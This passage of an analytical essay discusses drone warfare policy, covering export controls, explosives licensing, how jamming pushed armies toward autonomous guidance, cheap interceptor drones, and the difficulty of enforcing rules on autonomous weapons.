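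It is mostly too late to control the drones themselves. Their motors, cameras, batteries and circuit boards are ordinary commercial goods, many of them Chinese. China tightened its export controls on drones and parts in 2023 and 2024, yet the Russian and Ukrainian armies kept obtaining Chinese components, and Ukrainian companies began making more of their own. Restrictions built into the product have not lasted either. In January 2025 DJI, the largest manufacturer, stopped blocking its drones from flying into restricted areas of the United States and gave pilots warnings instead.

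Explosives are a better target for controls. Many countries already license them, few hobbyists need them, and an individual's drone is much less dangerous without them. Armies have their own supply, so this restriction helps only against individuals and weaker groups, who are also the attackers that defences are most likely to deter.

C.K. suggested that defences in aerial warfare could speed the development of more general-purpose weapons. The fibre-optic drone counts as horizontal proliferation because it is a new kind of weapon, but it does not fit that prediction well because the cable makes it less versatile than the drone it replaced. Autonomous guidance fits much better, since software that recognises a target without a pilot can be moved from one aircraft to another and, with some changes, to boats and ground vehicles. Jamming gave both armies an urgent reason to develop it, and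 they first applied it to the last part of the flight, where jamming tends to be strongest.

Armies would have wanted autonomous drones even without jamming, because skilled pilots are scarce and autonomy would let one person direct many drones. Civilian companies were improving computer vision anyway. C.K. is probably right that defence sped up this development, but nobody has measured by how much. Leaving soldiers unprotected to slow the technology would have done far more harm than good.

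The type of defence affects what attackers develop next. Jamming encourages them to make drones autonomous. Nets, guns and interceptors work whether or not a drone has a pilot, so they mainly encourage attackers to build faster drones and more of them. The defender's weapon is usually the more expensive one, but interceptors can be affordable. In 2025 Ukraine began using interceptor drones costing a few thousand dollars against Russia's larger long-range drones, which cost tens of thousands. A government that shares C.K.'s concern could put more of its money into physical defences and treat jamming as a temporary measure.

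It could also support rules on autonomous weapons. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for binding rules. Inspectors would have great difficulty enforcing them, because a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. Rules about conduct, such as a ban on letting software select people as targets, would be easier to apply after an attack if investigators could recover the drone and examine its program.
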